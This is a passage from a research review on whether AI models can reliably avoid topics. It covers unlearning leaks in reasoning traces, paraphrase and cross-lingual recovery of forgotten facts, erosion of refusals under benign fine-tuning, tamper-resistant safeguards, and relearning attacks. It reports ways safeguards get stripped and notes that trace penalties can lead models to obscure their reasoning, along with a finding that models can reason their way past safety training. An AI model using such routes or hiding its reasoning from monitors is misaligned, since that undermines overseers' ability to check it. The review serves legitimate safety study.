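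*CiPO* (2026) instead trains the model on preferences between outputs. A judge model scores each trace from 0 to 1 on how much it retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact. This is a stricter test than searching the trace for an exact phrase, since a model can reveal a fact without stating it.

### What a leaking trace proves

In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give reasons to be cautious about treating a leak as proof that the fact is still in the weights. They taught a distilled DeepSeek model about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and trained it to restate the author's biography in its trace. They then applied unlearning to the answers only. When the prompt contained the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces.

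That gap of 23 percentage points suggests hidden memory, but the model might also be repeating a template in the trace that the unlearning never touched. To test how much the measure depends on the trace, the researchers kept the weights the same and replaced each trace with a short neutral sentence. This lowered the share of answers in which the model completed the phrase to 37%. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share to 100%.

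A second model had a measured gap of −92 points. It had moved the biography outside the markers that enclose a trace, so the software usually recorded an empty trace. The unlearning had not worked at all, and its answers still contained every phrase.

A gap between trace and answer therefore does not show whether the weights keep the fact. The experiment was small and artificial, and its result applies best to models that have learned to recite a fixed text. It casts less doubt on the results for hazardous knowledge, because nobody had trained those models to copy the relevant facts into their traces. The Musk traces are also hard to explain as recitation, because the questions did not name Musk and the model had to work out who they were about.

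Maharjan and Liu also tested whether writing the subject's name in the trace helps the model answer. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Any change of prompt would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat, since the model had started with a perfect score. But such a large fall suggests that writing the name helps the model find the other facts. The effect could be larger than measured if the model sometimes broke the instruction, as models usually do on CoT-Control.

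### Setting aside everything after a date

Research on knowledge cutoffs comes closest to testing whether a model can set aside a whole domain. For example, to test an investment strategy on past data, a model has to reason as if it were still the past. If asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, it should not mention that Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often fail to keep a topic out of their reasoning when given only an instruction to do so. On short questions about events after the cutoff, GPT-5.4 gave the true later outcome 22% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. Most models leaked more about events one day after the cutoff than about events a month after it.

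The researchers train a model to criticise answers. Given a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, the model learns to explain whether the answer relies on knowledge from after that date. GPT-5.4 wrote the training explanations. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method cut leakage on short questions from 76.75% to 0.75%, while ordinary fine-tuning on good answers reduced it only to 35.5%. Leakage was still only 1.0 to 4.5% when the cutoff instruction was worded or placed differently than in training.

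Avoiding later knowledge was much harder in longer texts. When the same model wrote encyclopedia-style articles, the share of claims that relied on later knowledge fell only from 21.82% to 14.04%. Every claim in an article gives the model another chance to use later knowledge, whereas a short question gives it only one. The training does seem to teach the model something about dates in particular, because the share in articles returned to 22% when the researchers replaced the criticism of dates with criticism of factual errors in general.

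The near-zero leak rate for short questions doesn't show that the model kept the true outcome out of its reasoning. An answer counts as a leak only if it gives that outcome, so a model could recall it, withhold it and still get a perfect score. Ding and colleagues describe what the model learns as a gate that flags forbidden content, and such a gate needs access to the content it blocks. They also used models that don't write reasoning traces, so they didn't test whether a reasoning model could keep later events out of its trace.

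Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, though they used prompts rather than training. They told three models to ignore everything after a cutoff and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped when the question was only whether a named historical event had ever occurred. Llama-3.3-70B correctly denied that events after the cutoff had occurred 82% of the time with reasoning and 72% without it.

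The results were different when the later event mattered only indirectly. For example, a model might be asked, from the standpoint of 2019, how busy airports will be the following summer. The question does not mention the pandemic, but knowledge of it would change the answer. On these questions, step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 25.1% and Llama's from 39.0% to 32.6%, and left GPT-OSS-120B's almost unchanged at about 61%.

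Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to recall relevant facts from after the cutoff, which then affect its answer. Having the model restate the cutoff in one short sentence before answering worked better, raising GPT-4o's success rate to 64.6%. Recalling relevant facts in this way is a problem for any attempt to exclude a domain. The model can recognize a question that names the forbidden subject, but on other questions the subject comes up because it is relevant, and finding what is relevant is a large part of good reasoning.

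### What a clean trace proves

A model can also use its knowledge of a topic without naming the topic in its trace. Maharjan and Liu repeated their unlearning tests on much less famous people. The models' traces never named these people, so a test of the trace alone would have shown perfect avoidance, but the models still picked the right fact 60 to 90% of the time. The researchers think the models had kept direct links between facts about a person and did not need the name to connect them.

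Training on the trace could make this problem worse. OpenAI warns that this could make traces less useful for monitoring, and has committed not to train directly on its leading models' traces. Van Deventer and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training choices can make traces less informative and lead models to obscure their reasoning.

If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a forbidden topic in its reasoning trace, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer using information about the topic or by using it without mentioning the topic. The penalty would also make the trace less useful for finding out which of these the model had learned.

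R²MU avoids part of this problem because it changes the model's internal activity rather than scoring its text. But Wang and colleagues judged its success by traces and multiple-choice answers, so some of the knowledge may remain in a form that neither test detects.

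## Does avoidance survive paraphrase and indirect reference?

Refusals seem to survive most changes of wording, but facts a model was trained to forget often come back when someone rewords the question. Researchers test paraphrases, translations, aliases for the subject, and descriptions that replace its name. If a model had learned to avoid a topic based on meaning, none of these changes would matter.

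### Why avoidance can attach to wording

Training on examples changes which words a model is likely to write after other words. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "Where was Basil born?" with "I don't know". The model could learn to avoid the topic of Basil. It could also learn to say "I don't know" to any short question about a writer, or to avoid the words "Kuwait City" after his name. All three behaviors fit the training examples equally well.

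In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B forget 200 famous people, then asked for facts about them in several formats. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell, in per cent. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make texts about a person less likely. Concept redirection, the researchers' own method, edits the weights so that the model treats one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump.

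| Format | Refusal training | Gradient ascent | Concept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.1 | 42.5 | 71.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 34.0 | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| Answer spelled out by character | 19.2 | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| Multiple choice | 5.7 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Direct question about *other* people | 48.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, which was the format of its training examples, and almost failed on multiple choice. It also damaged answers about other people nearly as much, so the model had mostly learned to decline a certain kind of question. The effect of gradient ascent depended less on the type of question, but it suppressed particular words, and most of the effect disappeared when the model had to spell out the same answers.

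Concept redirection did best in every row, as expected of a method that targets the person rather than the text. It was still much weaker on multiple choice than on direct questions, partly because a model that knows nothing will sometimes guess the right letter.

### Refusals under new wording

In 2024, researchers found that refusals generalised poorly across grammatical tense. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports more encouraging results for five newer Qwen3.5 models. Replacing particular words in harmful prompts removed 15.7% of refusals in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 7.6% in the largest (27 billion).

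On a second set of harmful prompts, however, the largest model lost about 24% of its refusals, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Few of the new answers were dangerous. On the main set, the share of the largest model's responses that an automatic judge rated harmful rose by only 0.4 percentage points. A milder word can also make the request milder, so some of these lost refusals may not be failures.

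Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied the opposite mistake, in which models refuse harmless requests. They looked for cases where a model accepts one wording and refuses another with the same meaning. Some models were inconsistent across many kinds of request and others only in a few areas, but their overall refusal rates did not reveal this difference. Stricter models were not always less consistent.

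### Other languages and scripts

Hindi provides an unusually clean test because people can write the same sentence in Hindi script or in Latin letters. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used Hindi questions in Latin letters to make a model forget which genre a fictional author writes in. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Because both versions mean the same thing, the forgetting must have depended on the written form. The same pattern held on average across 16 training runs with two model families.

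Small changes in English wording matter too. After unlearning, one model gave an author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began with "What is".

Skow and colleagues also taught models facts about fictional authors in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, the models still gave the complete fact in 55.3% of their answers across the six languages. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 13.7% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3.1% to 16.9%.

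Forgetting carried over to other languages more when a model had learned the facts in only one language. The researchers unlearned the facts in that language, then asked about them in others while keeping the answers in the original language. Unlearning still removed 91 to 96% of what the model had learned, depending on the method. Real subjects are mentioned in many languages, so they are probably closer to the six-language case.

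Other studies differ on how far forgetting spreads between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes unlearning as largely specific to one language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that it often carries over between related languages but can weaken sharply across more distant ones and across scripts.

The best result comes from *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), where gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the facts almost inaccessible in every language tested. Using Arabic worked less well. But gradient ascent can also destroy a model's other knowledge, so the near-total forgetting may partly reflect general damage.

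These differences make sense if languages share some of a model's internal concepts but not all of them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. Models often did better when they could answer in the language they had learned a fact in, even if the question was in another. The more this helped for a pair of languages, the more unlearning in one tended to affect the other (correlation 0.50).

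### Aliases and indirect questions

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test whether a forgotten fact stays hidden when a question reaches it indirectly. They take facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books and turn them into six types of question, each based on a rule of logic. Their main score compares accuracy before and after unlearning:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

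A score of 100% means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means it has become more accurate. The table gives the average over all 18 combinations of the six unlearning methods and three models tested.

| Type of question | What the model has to do | Average forget quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 44 |
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain, such as from a person's country to its continent | 43 |
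| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule to one case | 36 |
| Modus tollens | Reason backwards from a consequence that is false | 34 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rule out the alternatives | 39 |
| Leibniz's law | Recognise the subject under another name or description | 47 |
| Conjunctive composition | Find what two things have in common | 53 |

Questions based on Leibniz's law are the closest to a plain change of wording. Under this law, if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. To build these questions, the researchers pair a fact with an alias of its subject, much as "the Boy Who Lived" can stand for Harry Potter. A language model then writes a question whose answer depends on the forgotten fact, without stating that fact.

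On average, aliases were no harder to block than direct questions, but results differed by method. Gradient ascent and two other methods change the weights to make the forgotten material less likely. These three leaked more through aliases than through direct questions in eight of nine cases. With one of them, forget quality in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.0% on direct questions to 39.8% on aliases. Other methods sometimes leaked less through aliases. RMU, the activity-scrambling method, scored 22.0% on direct questions in the same model and 81.6% on aliases.

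The other types also require deduction, which is a different problem from recognising a reworded question. A damaged model may fail them because it can no longer reason well. On the Wikidata facts, for example, one method reached a forget quality of 93.0% in Llama but halved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark.

### When every wording has to fail

Most tests include one question per fact. Under worst-case scoring, a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. This is strict, but it suits private data, where a single correct answer is a leak.

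In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 questions about five lesser-known events, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each paraphrase both alone and after three other questions with their answers. The share of facts that models could still produce was up to 43 percentage points higher than with a single wording.

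They also tested a small Phi-3 model that had unlearned ten famous people, this time with nine paraphrases per question. The table shows the percentage of direct questions the model answered correctly.

| | One wording | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.1 | 78.6 |
| Gradient difference (gradient ascent plus training on facts to keep) | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| NPO (treats the forgotten text as a bad example) | 24.4 | 50.4 |
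| DPO (trains the model to prefer a refusal) | 28.2 | 42.0 |

The original model also scores higher in the worst case, because some wordings help it recall facts that others don't. A fair comparison requires dividing each score by the original model's score in the same column. By that measure, NPO seems to leave 40% of the knowledge when tested with one wording and 64% in the worst case. Gradient difference seems to leave none with one wording and 28% in the worst case.

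Avoidance can hold up under this test. The researchers' own method, JensUn, trains a model to give a fixed reply such as "No idea". It left none of the 100 historical facts accessible, even when training used only one wording of each question, so a model can learn to avoid a fact in wordings it has never seen. Gradient ascent also left none accessible, but it wiped out the facts the model was supposed to keep, which JensUn largely preserved.

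JensUn was less effective for famous people. In the worst case, models could still answer 6.1% of direct questions for ten people and 16.9% for twenty. All these tests were in English, on models with at most eight billion parameters.

### How small chances add up

Even a rare leak matters if someone can keep asking. If each wording succeeds with probability *p*, and *k* wordings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

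1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model avoids a topic 98% of the time, the chance that it slips at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

A fact that leaks under one wording is more likely to leak under another, so real wordings are not independent. Suppose a fifth of the facts each have a 10% chance of leaking per wording and the rest never leak. The average chance per wording is 2%, but after 50 wordings only about 20% of the facts will have leaked. If each fact leaked under either all 50 wordings or none, the figure would stay at 2%.

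Singh and colleagues found signs that different question formats recover mostly the same facts. When they added fill-in-the-blank questions and hints to the paraphrases they had already tested, the worst-case score rose by at most one percentage point for any method.

Repeating the same question can also produce a leak, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models with one billion parameters questions about fictional authors and sampled 200 answers to each. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers reveals the fact. The last column shows what that chance would be if every answer to every question had the same independent chance of leaking. All figures are percentages.

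| Model | One answer | 128 answers | Formula for 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 88.6 | almost 100 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 | almost 100 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 | almost 100 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 | about 12 |
| Never trained on these authors | 16.9 | 62.2 | almost 100 |

The measured figures are well below the formula's, so the leaks are concentrated in some of the questions. The measured figures also come from the most random setting tested. In the least random setting, extra answers made little difference.

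Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models truly forget. But the model never trained on the authors still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below that rate, so it is not good evidence that the knowledge survived. NPO's 74.5% is better evidence because it is above it.

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly collects the model's leaked answers and trains against them. The trained model scores too far below the guessing rate for missing information about the authors to be the only explanation. It may have learned to give vague replies, or it may retain enough information about the true answers to avoid them.

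## Do refusals survive small fine-tuning runs?

Refusals often don't survive small fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning a chat model on 1,600 ordinary examples can make it comply with a fifth of the harmful requests it used to refuse, and sometimes with more than half. Training on general instructions with answers weakens refusals the most, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions usually leaves them intact.

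### Why refusals fade when nobody means to remove them

Many companies let customers fine-tune their models. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer who adapts a model for a school app without realising that this also weakens its refusals.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in a new dataset more likely. If x is a prompt, y is its answer in the dataset and p is the probability the model gives that answer, training minimises:

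loss = − average of log p(y | x)

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives an objective for fine-tuning on benign data, containing no harmful requests or refusals, in which the loss depends only on how well the model predicts that data. If a model that declines questions about Basil is trained on recipes, its refusals can change as a side effect because they depend on the same weights, and no term in the loss counteracts that change.

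Researchers first reported this in October 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises their finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers. The researchers' code page, *LLMs Finetuning Safety*, adds that safety declined more when each adjustment to the weights was larger or drew on fewer examples. It suggests that the model may forget its safety training, or that training on helpful answers may pull it away from harmlessness.

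Someone who *wants* to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning can usually do so cheaply, as Henderson and colleagues also found.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the fragility of refusals under fine-tuning to shallow safety alignment, in which training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer.

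To measure it, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared how a safety-trained model and its base model predicted each token of the answers. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

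The arithmetic of probabilities allows this shortcut. The probability of a whole harmful answer is:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest, given the first token)

Training can eliminate harmful answers by keeping the model from starting them, even if it would always finish one it had started. Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop partway through. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In training with rewards, a model that always refuses immediately is never penalized for what it would have written later had it started to comply.

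The opening words of an answer also strongly affect whether base models give harmful answers. Llama-2's base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had presumably learned from its training text that the rest of a refusal usually follows words like "I cannot".

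Qi and colleagues then tried to make the refusals deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with refusals. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to stop partway. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The divergence at later positions rose sharply. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful output 57.0% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%. The retrained model also lost fewer refusals in later benign fine-tuning, though training on harmful data could still undo them.

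Their other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the usual training pressure on each token by a weight:

weight = 2σ(β × (log p_original − log p_new))

σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the limit is. The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are the same, and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely than the original did. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after the fifth. Once a token is about 2.7 times as likely as before, its weight falls to 0.24 if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.95 if it comes later.

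This limit protected refusals well. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests before fine-tuning and 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. With the limit, it gave harmful answers to 3.2%, and its summaries were nearly as good. Gemma had little need for the limit. Without it, Gemma gave harmful answers to at most 2.9% of the requests after fine-tuning on any of the three benign datasets.

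Newer safety training can suppress unsafe answers well beyond their first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Its staged method suppressed these tokens about three times as much in total as standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. This should help a model recover after it starts an unsafe answer, but it doesn't directly show that the refusals would survive more fine-tuning.

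### What ordinary data does to newer models

The most thorough measurements come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five benign datasets, using 1,600 examples each time. Most runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the examples.

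For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each one complied with, according to a judge model. The ranges cover the three seeds. Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions, GSM8K contains school maths problems and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
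| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

If every answer that doesn't comply counts as avoidance, the durability of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals against Alpaca was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending only on the seed. Against GSM8K it was 1.0.

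Refusals can weaken after very little training. In the LoRA runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests had typically risen by 9 percentage points after 200 examples and 18 after 400, compared with 22 at the end. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did. After full fine-tuning on general or programming instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54 to 84% of the harmful requests.

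Even narrow tasks can weaken refusals. The maths problems badly weakened them in OLMo-2-13B, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that kept all its refusals in the table. Differences in training settings or safety tests probably explain the conflict. Knowing which dataset was used is therefore not enough to predict the effect on refusals.

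Adding refusals to the training data can backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes models that became easier to trick after training on refusals copied from another model. Leaving out refusals of borderline requests helped substantially, so the choice of examples seems to have caused much of the problem.

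Evidence on reasoning models is more limited. Cao and colleagues ran the same LoRA experiment on a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, its final answers already complied with 44% of the harmful requests. After training on general or programming instructions, the model almost stopped writing reasoning traces, presumably because the new examples had none, so the researchers couldn't fairly compare its refusals before and after. This loss of reasoning is a risk for developers who rely on reasoning to strengthen refusals.

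Keeping the reasoning may not solve this. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that benign reasoning training can leave models able to use their reasoning to bypass their safety training.

### The model still recognises the request

A model that stops refusing harmful requests might no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested which explanation holds, using probes that separate harmful from harmless requests. They trained the probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

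At the last token of the request, the probes kept 97 to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, models with clearly weaker refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% in the others. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (rank correlation −0.87), and much of the change was along the refusal direction known from earlier work.

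The result at the request was near-perfect partly because of the choice of test requests. With requests from unfamiliar sources, models with weaker refusals kept a median of 84% at the request and 46% just before the answer. The study also doesn't show that the change before the answer causes the compliance. But other papers have reached similar conclusions. *DataShield* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning doesn't impair a model's ability to recognize harm but makes it more compliant in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning disrupts the route from safety to output.

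*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also refines the idea of shallow alignment. It reports that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, although it shows clearly only at certain marker tokens. The recognition seems to be deep, and its link to refusal seems to be the weak part. That would help developers restore refusals after fine-tuning, but it would also mean that a refusal is not evidence that the model has no concept of the topic.

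### How to test a claim of durability

Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents a method called TAR and claims that adversaries cannot remove its safeguards even after hundreds of training steps. Another method, RepNoise, is designed to turn a model's internal activity on harmful material into noise. Qi et al. retested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small details of the test could reverse the result.

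Changing the order of the training examples was enough to undo RepNoise's protection in some runs. The original RepNoise test always used the same order. Qi et al. shuffled the examples and ran the test five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR's developers tested whether fine-tuning could restore dangerous biological knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They reported scores near 25% in two setups and about 45% in a third. When each setup was later rerun with five random seeds, the highest score passed 60% in all three, close to the original model's score.

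Both defences failed more consistently with a widely used training program than with their developers' own code. An early version of TAR scored near 25% in the standard question format, but above 45% when the questions came in ordinary chat format and graders read the whole answer. A later version fixed this weakness but became overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

RepNoise also failed a much milder test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

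Qi et al. also object to reporting averages. TAR's main result was a mean over 28 fine-tuning tests, and 20 of these used the same method and dataset with different settings. An attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works, so the defense's worst result matters more than the mean.

When fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident, the variation between random seeds also matters, because a customer may fine-tune only once and can't know whether that run was lucky. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10% of harmful requests with one seed and 36% with another.

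Qi et al. compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe, which might be certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about refusals would include the number and kind of training examples, the range of fine-tuning settings, the number of random seeds and the worst result.

Shared tests would help too, since developers have mostly chosen their own. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. It includes benign fine-tuning as well as attacks. A safeguard can be useful against accidents even if a determined attacker could remove it.

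### Political topics in DeepSeek-R1

Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests, which a model may refuse for many reasons. Political censorship is a simpler case of topic avoidance. It is also an unusual test, because the AI company Perplexity openly tried to train it away.

DeepSeek-R1 avoids subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, either by refusing or by giving the official position. In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to remove this avoidance. The training data consisted of about 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, according to a directory page, There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. This was a much larger effort than the fine-tuning runs above. According to the model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company checked the result with over 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and judge models.

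*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* tests the 70-billion-parameter versions of both models with a program that searches for refused subjects instead of using a fixed list of questions. The program has a model name sensitive subjects, checks which ones that model refuses, and uses those to find more. A subject counts as refused if at least three of six requests about it fail. R1 refused a wide range of political topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. Llama-3.3-70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned to make this version of R1, answered requests on all of these topics.

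At full precision, R1 1776 seemed free of the censorship. But when the researchers compressed its weights to eight bits each, it refused ten clusters of political topics, none of which the full-precision model refused. The compressed model skipped its reasoning and refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the full-precision model described the protests.

Perplexity's customers had run into the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served a compressed one, which was much more heavily censored. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

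Compression added no new training on politics, so the old avoidance must still have been recoverable from the retrained weights. A plausible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that Perplexity's training changed many weights only slightly, and rounding undid enough of those changes to bring the avoidance back. Their threshold could also miss some avoidance that remained at full precision, since a model that refused two requests in six would count as answering.

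## Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge usually comes back. Most unlearning methods make facts harder to reach without removing them from the weights, and further training can restore them, sometimes even when the new data doesn't contain them. A few newer methods are much more resistant to this, at least in small models. Leaving a subject out of the training data also works much better than standard unlearning, because the model then has to learn the subject from scratch.

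### How three common methods unlearn

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. If x is a question and y is the answer to forget, it minimises:

loss = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling until training ruins the rest of the model. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

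Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes the missing limit, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral Unlearning*. Let r be the probability the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient for each answer shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient is the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. If β is 1, this factor starts at 1 and drops to 0.2 once the answer is a ninth as likely as it was.

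RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the answers and changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The developer picks one layer, a random direction u and a strength c. If h is the hidden state at that layer and h₀ is what it was before unlearning, RMU minimises:

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

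The first term pushes the hidden states for every text about the forgotten subject towards the same meaningless state. The second keeps the hidden states for other texts where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The losses used in gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO measure the probability of the answer, which training can lower by weakening whatever produces the answer or by adding something that blocks it. RMU measures the activations of one layer, so the weights that hold the facts can stay mostly unchanged. If the knowledge is still there, later training may only have to undo whatever blocks it.

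### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. A fact has been removed when the model's weights contain no information about it, meaning that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had lost this fact would have the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

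Nobody can check this directly, so they devised a test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts, which is 628 questions.
4. Test it on the other 157.

If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some of them couldn't restore the others, but it could if unlearning had only made the model worse at producing facts of this kind.

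Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Their main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep. They scored each method by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

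For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

Part of that figure comes from guessing. If the original model gets 65% of four-choice questions right, a model that knows nothing would still get 25% right, for a recovery rate of 38%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean getting 57% right, far more than guessing would explain.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as recovery above 88% and reports a similar one from the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on questions about the years in which events happened from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining on other events raised it to 64.3%.

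Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on random birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning may look more durable on facts added this way than on facts from pretraining. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that test unlearning on facts about invented authors.

### What data is enough

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on facts from the forget set itself. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test whether less closely related text also brings back unlearned knowledge. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the texts were, from most to least relevant, about Harry himself, about wizards and magic in general, and *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler. None of these texts contained answers to the test questions.

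The table shows results for gradient ascent on three subjects. The scores measure word overlap with the original model's answers, from 0 to 1.

| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
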